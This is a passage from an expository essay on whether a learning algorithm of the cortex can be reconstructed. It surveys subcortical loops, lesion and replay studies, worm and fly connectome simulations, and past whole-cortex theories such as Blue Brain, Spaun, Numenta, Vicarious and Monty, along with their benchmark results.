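Rats show almost the reverse. Bence Ölveczky's laboratory at Harvard trained them to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, and each rat developed its own elaborate routine to fill the gap. Rats that lost motor cortex before training could not learn the task, but losing it afterwards did little harm to the skill. In 2021 Ashesh Dhawale and his colleagues reported that damaging the movement-related part of the striatum after training destroyed the routines. In 2022 Steffen Wolff and his colleagues silenced the striatum's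 inputs separately and found that rats needed the input from motor cortex only to learn the skill, but needed the input from the thalamus to perform it. In this task, motor cortex seems to help train the circuits below it, and the learned skill then seems to depend on those circuits.

If that is common, theorists who study only the cortex will sometimes look for a skill in the wrong place. But those rats had practised one fixed movement thousands of times. When Kevin Mizes and his colleagues used lights to show rats which lever to press next, damage to the same part of the striatum slowed the movements but left their order intact. Tasks that keep changing, including most of what people call thinking, may depend on the cortex for much longer.

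Byrnes thinks the striatum learns from scratch, as the cortex does, but with a different algorithm that makes short-term predictions. He thinks researchers can work out the two algorithms separately if they know what signals pass between them. The rat experiments support the idea that the striatum stores information of its own. They also suggest that a model of the cortex without a striatum would be hard to test on motor skills, because there would be no striatum for the cortex to train.

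### The shallow brain

Suzuki and colleagues go further than Byrnes and question the usual picture of the cortex as a tall hierarchy. For example, three areas that control eye movements all exchange signals with the thalamus, and each has its own connection to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that moves the eyes. The three areas therefore connect to the superior colliculus in parallel, although the usual picture has them passing signals up from primary visual cortex to the frontal lobe. Suzuki and colleagues propose that the entire cortex works partly in parallel, as one very wide layer whose outputs the basal ganglia help to select and combine.

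This hypothesis would make some learning much easier. If a cortical column already represents something useful, such as a face, an animal can learn what to do about faces by changing only the synapses from cortex to striatum, without sending an error back through a stack of cortical areas. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't explain how the column came to represent faces. That is most of what a reconstruction of the cortex has to explain, so the hypothesis makes the credit assignment problem smaller but doesn't solve it.

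*A computational architecture incorporating shallow brain networks* (Lee, Baracco and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with a short subcortical pathway and a cortical hierarchy. The model had to look towards the brighter of two squares on some trials and away from it on others. The subcortical pathway led most of the easy decisions and the cortical hierarchy most of the hard ones. Looking away took the model 52 milliseconds longer on average, the same difference as in monkeys. But the team had built in the connection that stops the subcortical pathway from answering on look-away trials, so part of this result follows from the design. Lee and colleagues, two of whom helped propose the hypothesis, wrote that nobody had yet proved it experimentally or computationally.

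### Learning without a hippocampus

In 1953 a surgeon removed most of the hippocampus and some nearby cortex from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Molaison, known for decades as H.M., was 27. Afterwards he could hold a conversation, and his IQ was 112, slightly higher than before, but he forgot new events within minutes. He could still learn some skills. Over three days he got much better at tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, although he never remembered having tried it before.

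H.M. had learned to speak and gone through school before he lost his hippocampus, so his case can't show whether the cortex needs the hippocampus to learn language or school subjects. In 1997, Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and her colleagues described three young people who had suffered damage to both hippocampi, one at birth, one at age four and one at nine. Their hippocampi were roughly half the normal size. They couldn't reliably say what had happened that day or find their way around familiar places. Yet all three had attended ordinary schools, and their language, reading and factual knowledge were average or a little below.

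This is the best evidence that part of cortical learning can happen without one of the loops, but some hippocampus remained, and later scans of Jon, the one injured at four, showed that his was still active when he remembered something. Jon also learned new facts less efficiently than other people. H.M. learned very few facts after his operation, perhaps because he was an adult or because he had also lost the cortex next to the hippocampus. So the cortex can probably acquire language and general knowledge with very little help from the hippocampus, if it gets enough repetition.

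### Why two speeds of learning might help

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed what is now called the theory of complementary learning systems to explain why the brain would have both a hippocampus and a cortex. The hippocampus stores single experiences quickly, and the cortex learns slowly from many of them. A cortex that learned everything quickly would keep damaging what it already knew.

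A unit with two weights is enough to show the problem. It should output 1 for an animal that flies and 0 for one that doesn't. The first input is 1 for any bird, and the second is 1 only for penguins. After training on ordinary birds, the unit has weights of 1 and 0, so it wrongly outputs 1 for a penguin. If it is then trained only on penguins, the standard rule lowers both weights equally until they reach 0.5 and −0.5. The output for a penguin is now correct, but the output for a robin has dropped to 0.5. If training alternates between penguins and robins, the weights move towards 1 and −1, which give the correct output for both.

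The cortex can't make a robin appear after every penguin, but the hippocampus could supply memories of robins. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and McNaughton found that hippocampal neurons that had fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept. Later work showed that this replay can run through a whole route in a fraction of a second, and that some of it coincides with replay in the cortex. In 2009 Gabrielle Girardeau and her colleagues used electrical pulses to interrupt the bursts of hippocampal activity in which most replay occurs, for an hour after each training session. These rats learned a maze more slowly than rats that received the same number of pulses outside the bursts.

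The division between fast learning in the hippocampus and slow learning in the cortex isn't strict. In 2007 Dorothy Tse and her colleagues spent weeks teaching rats where in an arena to dig for each of six flavours of food. The rats then learned the locations of two new flavours in a single trial. The researchers destroyed the hippocampus 48 hours later, and the rats still remembered the new locations. New facts that fit what the cortex has already stored may require few changes to it, so learning them quickly does little damage to existing memories.

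On this theory, the hippocampus mostly provides training data in a useful order. Engineers can do that crudely by storing old examples and mixing them with new ones, a common method in machine learning. They may not need to know how the hippocampus does it, but a faithful reconstruction would have to include which experiences get replayed and how often.

### How much the loops add

Some people think the loops matter more than the cortical algorithm. Someone who had modelled the basal ganglia argued to Byrnes in 2025 that the cortex and a transformer both build a large predictive model of the world. On this view, language models have nothing like the subcortical areas, so human-level AI may be a language model with some extra parts. *Contributions of Lower Structures to Higher Cognition* makes a related argument from evolution, describing the subcortex as the source of operations that the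 cortex elaborated.

The idea that a language model is like a cortex without a hippocampus has some appeal. A model that can't save anything resembles H.M., who kept his old knowledge and could follow a conversation but couldn't add it to his long-term memory. But a missing hippocampus is a poor explanation for why language models train on thousands of times as many words as a child hears. The young people Vargha-Khadem studied learned to talk with badly damaged hippocampi, and they presumably heard about as much speech as other children. The thalamus, the basal ganglia or the cortex could still be part of the explanation.

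A reconstruction of the cortex probably has to include the thalamus. This is a modest addition in some ways, because the thalamus has few types of excitatory cell and, as O'Reilly and colleagues note, these cells hardly connect to one another. In a machine that only has to be useful, a module that learns from reward could replace the basal ganglia, and a store of past examples could replace the hippocampus. A faithful reconstruction would need separate learning rules for both, and might need them for the cerebellum too. *Cerebellar Contribution to Preparatory Activity in Motor Neocortex* reports that cerebellar output helps to sustain activity in the same frontal area that Guo's team studied.

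The published evidence is better for the loops that are easier to replace. Dopamine researchers have an equation that predicts when single neurons will fire, and an experiment showing that the signal causes learning. Nobody has both for a training signal within the cortex. Research on the hippocampus includes decades of evidence from patients and the clearest case of plasticity from a single event. Evidence on how the thalamus contributes to cortical learning is much weaker. Even the figure of one to six strong inputs per pulvinar cell, which matters to O'Reilly's theory, comes from indirect evidence.

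## Has a complete wiring diagram been enough to understand a nervous system?

Nobody who theorises about the cortex has had a complete wiring diagram of it. Researchers who study the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* have had one for its nervous system since 1986, so they have had the longest time to learn how much wiring reveals. The worm is a millimetre long and has about 1,000 cells. In the hermaphrodite, the sex most laboratories use, 302 of them are neurons.

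John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues published the map in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*, after tracing the neurons through thousands of electron microscope images. The map wasn't quite complete. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) describes a major gap in the nerve cord along the worm's belly, where earlier researchers had assumed a few traced neurons were typical of the rest. Others have since mapped both sexes, including the male's 385 neurons, according to Lab Manager's *First Complete Wiring Diagram of an Animal's Nervous System*.

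### How the map helped explain a reflex

The worm *C. elegans* crawls backwards when touched lightly on the head and forwards when touched on the tail. Chalfie, Sulston and colleagues (1985), in *The neural circuit for touch sensitivity in Caenorhabditis elegans*, used the worm's wiring to trace the circuit responsible, which consists of six touch receptors, five pairs of interneurons and 69 motor neurons. They then killed selected cells with a laser early in development and tested how the worms responded to touch.

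Three receptors in the front half of the body trigger the backward crawl, and two near the tail trigger the forward one. The sixth, PVM, also responds to touch, but *Mechanosensory molecules and circuits in C. elegans* describes it as neither necessary nor sufficient for the escape, a finding that required the laser experiments.

The map was still very useful. Killing every possible pair of neurons in the worm would take 45,451 experiments, and Chalfie's team used the map to choose the few worth doing. Wicks and Rankin (1995), in *Integration of mechanosensory stimuli in Caenorhabditis elegans*, later started from the same circuit to look for the neurons that make a worm back away from a tap on its dish. Worms respond less and less to repeated taps, which is a simple form of learning.

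To simulate the tap circuit, Wicks and Rankin needed to know which connections excite and which inhibit, but the wiring diagram didn't include that. In 1996 they and Chris Roehrig tried different combinations of excitatory and inhibitory connections in a model and looked for the ones that reproduced the behaviour of worms with particular neurons missing. They were using the behaviour to work out the circuit's properties, whereas one would hope to use a wiring diagram to work out the behaviour.

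### Signals that the map leaves out

Electron microscope images show where two neurons meet and roughly how many synapses they share. They often don't show how strongly one neuron affects the other, or even whether it excites or inhibits it. Gene expression can help determine this, but not always. For example, the worm neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with one transmitter, yet excites AIY by releasing a neuropeptide.

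Randi, Sharma and colleagues measured the signals between neurons directly in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They bred worms whose neurons respond to purple light and glow when active. They held each worm still and stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds while recording the others in its head. They tested 113 worms and covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs (6%), the second neuron responded to the first consistently enough to pass a strict statistical test.

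The team then compared the measurements with predictions from anatomy. Their model based each connection's strength on its number of synapses and its sign on gene expression, then simulated signals spreading along every route. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but the sizes matched so badly that predicting the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. Many pairs joined by a direct synapse reliably showed no response.

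Wrong guesses about strengths and signs could explain a bad match, so the team chose the values that best fitted the measurements, without adding connections to the map. The match improved but was still poor. Randi and colleagues acknowledge that the model's other assumptions, such as how quickly neurons respond, may also be wrong.

Part of the mismatch came from signals that don't cross synapses. The team repeated the experiment in mutant worms that can't properly release neuropeptides, and anatomy predicted these worms' signals somewhat better than those of normal worms. A neuron called RID, which has only a few weak outgoing connections, strongly affected three types of neuron that, based on anatomy, should not have responded. In the mutants those responses shrank or disappeared. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only through neuropeptides, and the true number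 is probably higher. Some of the signals took less than a second, so neuropeptides can carry fast signals as well as slowly adjust a worm's general state.

These results may not apply directly to the cortex. The engineered worms crawl at about an eighth of the normal speed, so their nervous systems may not be typical. Neuropeptides also have very little distance to travel in a worm, and Randi and colleagues think their signaling may be slower or weaker in larger brains.

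Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, worked out how many peptide routes between neurons the worm could have. They combined laboratory tests of which peptides activate which receptors with data on which neurons use the genes for each. They kept only the pairs of neurons whose fibres run close enough together for a peptide to drift between them. Chemical synapses join about 2.5% of possible pairs. Peptides could join 34%, or 44% if they can drift anywhere within the same part of the body. Two neurons called CAN have no chemical synapses, but peptides could connect them to much of the nervous system.

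These are only possible routes. Randi's team found responses in just 6% of pairs, counting every kind of signal. Their test was strict, but many of the peptide routes probably also are inactive in a resting worm, take longer than 30 seconds to act, or only change how a neuron responds to something else.

The worm's internal state matters too. In 2015 Andrew Gordus and colleagues found that a neuron that senses odours responded reliably to the same smell, while an interneuron it contacts responded only sometimes, depending on what other neurons were doing when the smell arrived. A wiring diagram can show that those neurons could affect the interneuron's response, but not what they are doing at a given moment.

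### What simulated worms do

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, aims to simulate the whole worm, including its body. In 2018 Andrey Palyanov and other members showed a simulated body swimming through liquid and crawling over gel. The movement emerged from the physics of the body, but the team had programmed the wave of muscle contractions that drove it. In a real worm, the nervous system produces that wave. OpenWorm's *Master Reference List* includes Chalfie's touch experiments among the results for checking the simulation. Those experiments would be a good test of a model that nobody had tuned to reproduce their results.

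*Neural Interactome* (2019) describes a simulation of the nervous system without a body. The researchers sent constant currents into the tail's touch receptors and into two interneurons already known to drive forward movement. Groups of neurons began to oscillate, as one would expect during crawling. The researchers hadn't programmed this rhythm, but they had adjusted the currents by hand until the oscillations were strong.

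In December 2024 Mengdi Zhao and colleagues in Beijing published BAAIWorm, a simulation that connects 136 neurons to a body that can sense food. The simulated worm heads for food along a zigzag path, much as real worms do. The team adjusted the connections between neurons until the neurons' activity resembled recordings from living worms, and fitted the connections from neurons to muscles so that the body would crawl. The path towards food is therefore partly emergent, but it depends on this fitting as well as on the wiring diagram.

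Other recent models focus on neural activity. *Ensemble dynamics and information flow deduction from whole-brain imaging data* (2024) fits a model to recordings, then stimulates the model's neurons to see how activity spreads. The results depend on the network's earlier activity. In *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025), the simulated neurons settle into a state that favours forward movement without stimulation. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) acknowledges that its simulations leave out signals that bypass synapses.

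None of these models produces the worm's range of behaviour from anatomy alone. Even a model that crawled would not explain how the worm learns, because a simulation can crawl with connections that never change.

### Wiring plus a task

Some of the best predictions from wiring have come from the fruit fly, even though its brain has about 400 times as many neurons as the worm has. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) simulated the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. Their model had 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections.

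They assumed that neurons of the same type have the same properties, and that a connection with ten synapses is twice as strong as one with five between the same two types. This left only 734 unknown numbers, mostly the strength of a single synapse for each pair of connected types. Without the map, they would have had to estimate more than a million. They set the unknown numbers by training the network with backpropagation to detect motion in film clips. The training used no recordings of neural activity.

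The researchers trained 50 versions of the model and compared the ten best with results from 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond more to light getting brighter, and others to light getting dimmer. The typical prediction from the ten models was right for all 32 cell types whose preference was known from experiments. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5, the fly's known motion detectors, detect motion.

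The model needed both the wiring and training on the task to predict cells' responses well. With the correct wiring but random values for the unknown numbers, it could still predict whether a cell preferred brightening or dimming, but it predicted the cell's preferred direction of motion poorly. A model trained on the task with only a list of which cell types connect also made poor predictions. The sign of each connection, which the team took from gene expression, was important for predicting responses to brightness.

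Even together, the wiring and the task didn't always determine how a cell would respond. Real T4c cells respond to upward motion, but the modeled T4c cells preferred upward motion in some of the 50 models, downward motion in others, and neither in the rest. The upward group had the smallest average error on the task, 5.297, but the downward group was only slightly worse at 5.316. In the downward group, two types of cell that feed T4c had swapped their preferences for brightening and dimming, so recording from either type in a real fly would show which group was right. This is a small, fixable case of the underdetermination that threatens the strong reconstruction claim.

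The fly's wiring is also sparse, meaning that each neuron connects to only a few others. To test whether this helped, the researchers built artificial networks that recognised handwritten digits, then tried to recover each network's activity from its connections and its task. The typical correlation between predicted and real activity was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, but fell to 0.38 at 80%. When they also used estimates of connection strength, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density. This is encouraging for the cortex, where most pairs of neurons don't connect, but the MICrONS map cuts off the axons that leave its small block of tissue.

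A bigger problem is that the training only finds plausible parameter values for an adult circuit. Neither the fly model nor the network that the MICrONS researchers trained on their mouse's recordings shows how the animal came to see.

### Wiring plus transmitters

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated about 127,400 neurons, nearly the whole central brain of a fly, without training the model. They gave every neuron the same simple electrical properties and used software predictions of which transmitter each neuron releases to determine whether it would excite or inhibit its targets. Each synapse changed the receiving neuron's voltage by the same amount, 0.275 millivolts, which was the only number they had to choose themselves.

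Activating the simulated sugar-sensing neurons also activated MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts. This happened in every simulation with the real connection strengths, but in only one of 100 with the strengths shuffled. The transmitter information also mattered, because bitter tastes stop a fly from feeding by inhibiting this pathway, and a model with only excitatory connections couldn't reproduce that.

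The researchers then activated 106 types of neuron in living flies, one at a time, and watched whether the mouthparts extended. The model had predicted that 11 types would extend them, and 10 did. It missed four other types that also did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, though predicting "no" for every type would have scored 87%. Across 164 predictions of all kinds, 91% were correct, or 84% if this experiment is excluded. More impressively, the model predicted that a group of taste neurons previously linked to attraction would discourage feeding, and experiments confirmed it.

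The model missed a neuron that probably works by inhibiting an inhibitor. Simulated neurons stay silent until something excites them, so an inhibitory neuron has nothing to suppress unless another input is active. The model also underestimated the importance of a neuron called Usnea, which seems to depend on neuropeptides. Inhibition and neuropeptides are also among the things that make the worm's wiring hard to interpret.

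The two studies asked different questions, so they don't show that a wiring diagram is enough for flies but not for worms. Shiu's team mostly asked whether a signal would get through a few well-studied pathways. Randi's team asked how large the response would be between every pair of neurons they could measure, which is much harder to predict. The fly model might do badly on that test too. Its successes suggest that a wiring diagram with connections marked as excitatory or inhibitory can identify the important neurons in a pathway, even when it can't predict exactly what they will do.

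In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (2024), Sebastian Seung uses the fly's wiring to predict that six types of cell help it see shapes. No one had yet recorded from these cells, and he offers the prediction for experimenters to test.

### Does the microprocessor test still matter?

Jonas and Kording, who had their microprocessor's complete wiring diagram, also looked for patterns in the activity of the whole chip. They found rhythms that resembled brain waves, and patterns that matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. The chip does use both signals, but finding them doesn't reveal that it repeatedly fetches an instruction, carries it out and moves on to the next.

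Jonas and Kording see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains, which also contain modules and rhythms whose purpose is hard to infer, although they accept that brains do far more in parallel than processors and that evolution is nothing like a design team. They also concede that their experiment was partly at fault, because removing transistors could have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation instead of running a whole game.

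A better reply is that researchers used wiring, lesions and recordings to identify the neurons responsible for the worm's touch reflex and the fly's motion detection. These circuits have neurons dedicated to a particular job, whereas the games on the chip use mostly the same parts.

If the cortex is uniform, with every area learning by the same procedure, it resembles the chip in this respect. Damage to one area would mostly show what that area had learned, just as damage to a memory chip shows which files were on it. The methods that worked for the touch reflex could then identify each area's function but still reveal little about the procedure the areas share.

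### Is the worm a fair comparison?

Byrnes argues that explaining everything the worm's nervous system does may be harder than explaining a known list of human abilities. Evolution could have kept a small feature of a worm neuron because it helps in a situation that arises once in several generations, or the feature could be a harmless side effect. Without knowing everything the nervous system is for, nobody can say which features an explanation should include. Byrnes therefore rejects the argument, sometimes made by sceptics, that understanding the cortex must be hopeless if nobody can explain the worm's 302 neurons after decades with their wiring diagram.

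One reader objected that Byrnes was comparing a few human abilities with everything the worm does. Byrnes agreed that any particular worm behaviour, such as escaping a predator, should be much easier to explain than human intelligence. His argument is right about the difficulty of explaining the whole worm, and it's a good answer to anyone who treats explaining the whole worm as a step towards brain-like AI.

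But it doesn't explain Randi's results. The team asked only which neurons would respond when they activated another one, not what any neuron was for. Their predictions were poor partly because the anatomy left out signals between neurons. The cortex also has neuropeptides and unknown synaptic strengths, and knowing what its learning is for doesn't tell us about either.

Byrnes could reply that engineers don't need to predict the cortex's signals, only to write code that does the same useful thing. The tap reflex shows what they might miss. It's easy to write a program that responds 10% less strongly after each tap, so that its eleventh response is about a third the size of its first. But in 1992 Catharine Rankin and Bill Broster found that worms recover faster after taps that come close together than after taps spaced further apart, an effect the simple program lacks. This effect might be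 a useful feature of how worms learn or an accident of their chemistry, and we can't tell which just from knowing that the reflex should weaken.

The fly study gives Byrnes better support, because knowing the task made up for hundreds of missing measurements. But the researchers also had a detailed wiring diagram and could state the task precisely enough to train a network on it. Someone reconstructing cortical learning has neither a complete wiring diagram nor an agreed training signal.

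The fly's learning centre, the mushroom body, is a fairer comparison than the worm's whole nervous system. It learns which smells predict good or bad outcomes, and Byrnes counts it among the circuits that learn from scratch. Its wiring shows that dopamine neurons reach the same compartments where odour-carrying neurons contact the output neurons, which strongly suggests where learning happens. But the wiring doesn't show what dopamine does to the synapses there. In 2015 Toshihide Hige and colleagues activated dopamine neurons while a fly smelled an odour, and recorded from an output neuron. The synapses carrying that odour weakened, even when the output neuron wasn't firing. A theorist who had assumed Hebb's rule would have been wrong about both the direction of the change and its cause.

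## What did earlier theories of the whole cortex build?

Theorists have been proposing algorithms for the whole cortex for more than fifty years, and many of them also built software or robots. Nothing they built learns as broadly as a mouse does. Some projects never produced anything that learned, while others matched or beat the standard methods of their day at one task but never extended that success to other tasks.

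### Marr's theory and the Blue Brain

David Marr published *A Theory for Cerebral Neocortex* in 1970, years before he separated the three levels of explanation. He proposed that the cortex sorts its input into classes. For example, if things with fur and whiskers also tend to have tails, a cell that comes to represent that cluster of features lets an animal infer the tail before seeing it. In Marr's circuit, some cells respond to small combinations of inputs, and a pyramidal cell uses those combinations to estimate how likely it is that the current input belongs to its class. He assigned functions to several known types of cortical cell and suggested that new classes form during sleep, from memories held in the hippocampus.

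Marr worked this out mathematically but never ran it, so there is no result to compare with the pattern classifiers of 1970. His theory of the cerebellum, published a year earlier, was a better account of the biology. It predicted which synapses would change during learning, and in 1982 Masao Ito's group found that they did, although they weakened where Marr had expected them to strengthen. Marr later complained that even a correct theory of the cerebellum wouldn't tell anyone how to program a mechanical arm. In 1973 he moved to MIT to work on computer vision, and his theory of the neocortex is now known mainly as a precursor to later ones.

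Henry Markram, who had measured how the timing of spikes changes synapses, started the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne in 2005 to simulate cortical tissue cell by cell. This was probably the most literal attempt to rebuild the cortex from published papers. *Big Neuroscience* (Larson, 2015) describes how researchers took numbers from a paper, traced its printed graphs to recover the equations behind them, and fitted a standard model of how neurons fire. The first simulation usually did not match the experiment, so they adjusted the numbers until it did. Markram's group predicted unmeasured connections using software that had learned from known ones. The predictions scored nearly 80% on a measure that penalises both missed and invented connections. Larson worries that errors at each stage carry over into the simulated circuit.

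On 22 July 2009, Markram told a TED conference in Oxford that he could simulate a human brain within 10 years, a much bigger goal than simulating a piece of tissue. *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019) reports that he said he would send a hologram to give a talk if it worked. In 2013 he became the founding director of the European Union's Human Brain Project and again said that a cell-level simulation would take a decade.

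In 2015 Markram's group published a simulation of a small block of a young rat's cortex, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. It had one neuron for every 2.8 million in a human brain. The simulation reproduced several activity patterns that experimenters had recorded, but the group did not give it a task to learn. The ten years ended in 2019 without a simulated human brain.

By then the Human Brain Project had changed direction. In July 2014, more than 800 people signed a petition criticising its narrowing goals, including the removal of a neuroscience subproject with 18 laboratories, and Markram lost his leading role the following year. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that the project finally received €607 million of the €1 billion it had expected. The Human Brain Project's *Spotlights on major achievements*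 (2023) lists 155 institutions and more than 2,500 publications, and another project summary includes 3D brain atlases, personalised brain medicine and brain-inspired computing among its achievements. Other researchers can use much of this, but none of it is a learning algorithm for the cortex. The project ended in 2023 and Blue Brain in 2024, when a new non-profit, the Open Brain Institute, took over Blue Brain's models.

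### Edelman's robots and Spaun

Gerald Edelman, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on antibodies, thought that brains learn by selection. In his theory, development produces many different groups of neurons, and experience strengthens the groups whose responses are useful, as measured by innate "value" signals. His team tested this in a series of simulations and robots called Darwin, which he hoped would eventually lead to a conscious machine.

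Darwin VII, described in 2002, had about 20,000 simulated neuronal units. It picked up blocks with its gripper and "tasted" them by measuring how well they conducted electricity. It learned to tell from a block's pattern whether it would taste good or bad. Darwin X, from 2005, had a simulated hippocampus and learned to find a hidden platform in a room. These were good experiments on how brain areas might work together, but engineers had simpler ways to distinguish two patterns or find a place in a room.

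The best comparison with conventional methods came in 2005, when Edelman's institute entered a robot based on a Segway scooter in a series of exhibition soccer games, and it beat a conventionally programmed team from Carnegie Mellon University. The results also depended on the robot's motors and kicking mechanism, so a few games can't show how much the simulated brain contributed. Edelman died in 2014, but Jeffrey Krichmar, who led much of the robot work, still builds brain-based robots as research tools.

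Chris Eliasmith's Spaun, published in 2012, combined more abilities in one model than any of the Darwin robots. It had 2.5 million simulated neurons representing parts of the cortex, the basal ganglia and the thalamus. Spaun looked at images of digits and symbols and wrote its answers with a simulated arm. It could do eight tasks, such as remembering a list, counting, and completing a pattern like those in an intelligence test, and switch between them without anyone changing the model.

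Spaun recognised 94% of handwritten digits, compared with about 98% for people. In the same year, the best conventional network got 99.77% right on a standard collection of digits, so Spaun's error rate was about 26 times as high. Simulating one second of Spaun took about 2.5 hours of computing. Spaun learned very little while running. Eliasmith's team calculated most of the connection strengths in advance from the functions they wanted it to compute, and its connections changed mainly during a simple gambling task.

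A later version had 6.6 million neurons and performed more tasks. Eliasmith also co-founded Applied Brain Research, which designs low-power chips for speech. The chips use a type of network from related research, but engineers train it with backpropagation.

### Three methods that worked on one kind of problem

Stephen Grossberg introduced adaptive resonance theory in 1976 to explain how a brain can learn new things without losing old ones. In the simplest version, which he developed with Gail Carpenter, each category stores a list of expected features. Suppose an input has ten features and the most strongly activated category has seven of them on its list. The match is 0.7. If the network's match threshold, called vigilance, is 0.6, the network accepts the category and learns by trimming its list to the seven shared features. If vigilance is 0.8, the network rejects the category, leaves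 it unchanged and tries another. If no category matches well enough, the network starts a new one.

In 1991 Carpenter, Grossberg and John Reynolds tested a version called ARTMAP on descriptions of 8,124 mushrooms, each either edible or poisonous. It got every mushroom right after training on fewer than half of them. An earlier program, STAGGER, had levelled off at 95% accuracy after 1,000 examples. Other researchers later found that four short rules sort all the mushrooms correctly, so the problem is easier than it sounds. Boeing also put adaptive resonance networks to practical use in the 1990s, to find existing designs for aircraft parts so that engineers didn't have to draw similar ones again.

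A small group of people still use adaptive resonance, mostly to sort data that arrive one item at a time. It hasn't become a serious competitor to deep networks on large collections of photographs or text.

Jeff Hawkins had a similar experience with his first theory, hierarchical temporal memory. He, Donna Dubinsky and Dileep George founded Numenta in 2005 to turn it into working software. In the later versions, a simulated cell that recognises the start of a familiar sequence gets ready to fire. If the predicted input arrives, the cell fires before its neighbours and silences them. An input that no cell was ready for counts as a surprise, so the method is well suited to detecting faults in a stream of data, such as the load on a server.

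Subutai Ahmad and his colleagues at Numenta reported in 2017 that it scored 70.1 out of 100 on a benchmark for this job, which Numenta had designed. Twitter's detector scored 47.1, but another program, CAD OSE, scored 69.9. In 2021 Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh, who had no part in the benchmark, argued that it and other popular benchmarks contain mislabelled data and problems that are too easy, so small differences in score mean little. Numenta later turned to making conventional deep networks run faster, and Hawkins's research on the cortex moved to the Thousand Brains Project, now a separate non-profit.

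George left Numenta and co-founded Vicarious in 2010 with Scott Phoenix, who said in 2014 that the company wanted to translate the neocortex into computer code. Its best-known result, the recursive cortical network, represents a letter's surface separately from its outline, which is made of pieces that can shift slightly relative to their neighbours. The network first identifies candidate letters, then searches for the combination that best explains the whole image, including places where one letter hides part of another.

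In 2017 George and his colleagues tested the recursive cortical network on text CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites used to keep out automated programs. It solved 66.6% of Google's reCAPTCHAs, compared with about 87% for people, and 57.4% of Yahoo's. Security researchers consider a type of CAPTCHA broken if a program can solve 1% of them. Google's deep network had already solved 99.8% of the hardest reCAPTCHAs, but it was trained on millions of labelled examples, while the recursive cortical network needed only a few clean examples of each character. When George's team put 25% more space between the letters, a conventional network's accuracy fell from about 90% to 7%, while the recursive cortical network's accuracy rose. On a test of reading text in photographs, the recursive cortical network slightly beat the best deep network with about 300 times less data.

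This is probably the best result any theory in this group has achieved compared with the methods of its day. But it mostly concerned letters, and Google stopped supporting text reCAPTCHAs in 2018. Vicarious turned to industrial robots. In 2022 Alphabet's robotics company, Intrinsic, bought Vicarious for about $100 million, reportedly less than investors had put in. George went to DeepMind with some of the research team before moving to Astera.

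### How Monty learns and recognises objects

Monty, named after Mountcastle, is the first software built on the thousand-brains theory. In Monty, a learning module plays the role of a cortical column. A sensor module sends it readings from one small patch of surface at a time, including the patch's position, orientation, curvature and colour. The programmers supplied the formulas that turn camera and depth images into these readings, so Monty doesn't have to learn them.

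To teach Monty a mug, the researchers tell it what the object is and which way it is turned. As the sensor scans the surface, the learning module tracks the sensor's position on the mug by adding up its movements, and stores what the sensor detects at each point. The finished model is a cloud of points in three dimensions, each with a surface direction and colour. Storing a point takes one step and doesn't affect the models of other objects. Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, call this the simplest possible form of Hebbian learning, because it links a feature to a location that is active at the same moment. This method also avoids most of the credit assignment problem, because the researchers have already told Monty which object each point belongs to.

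The module recognises an object by elimination. Suppose the first patch is a gently curved red surface. It could be almost anywhere on a mug or a soup can, so the module starts a separate hypothesis for each object, location and rotation that would fit. Then the sensor moves 6 centimetres to the left. Each hypothesis implies a new position on its object, so the module compares the new reading with what it has stored near that position. A matching surface direction adds evidence for the hypothesis and a mismatch removes it. A matching colour also adds evidence, but the wrong colour doesn't remove any, because a mug can be any colour. Monty stops when one hypothesis is far enough ahead of the rest, or after 500 steps.

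Monty can speed this up by looking where its two leading candidates differ most, such as where a mug would have a handle. In one test, this reduced the typical number of steps only from 30 to 28. Voting made a bigger difference. Several modules, each with its own patch, exchange hypotheses after allowing for the distance between their patches. If one module's patch seems to be on the rim of a mug, the module can work out where on the mug its neighbour's patch should be, and its vote supports only the neighbour's hypotheses that match that location. With more modules, Monty needed far fewer movements and was about as accurate.

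### Monty's test results

Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty in a simulator with 77 household objects, such as cutlery, cups and boxes, shown one at a time. Monty had learned each object from 14 angles.

| Test | Objects named correctly |
|---|---|
| Orientations seen in training | 98.6% |
| Same orientations, noisy readings | 95.1% |
| New orientations | 93.0% |
| New orientations and noise | 88.1% |
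| New orientations, noise, and every object the same blue | 73.1% |

The last result is impressive, since many of these objects have similar shapes. The researchers also compared Monty with vision transformers, which are deep networks for images. After one view of each object, Monty named about 50% correctly from new angles, while a transformer trained only on these objects managed about 30%. A transformer already trained on 14 million photographs could match Monty at naming objects but was worse at judging their orientation. When the objects were taught one after another, Monty forgot very little, while the transformer forgot most of what it had learned. Monty's training also took about 528 million times fewer calculations than the second transformer's, counting that transformer's training on the photographs.

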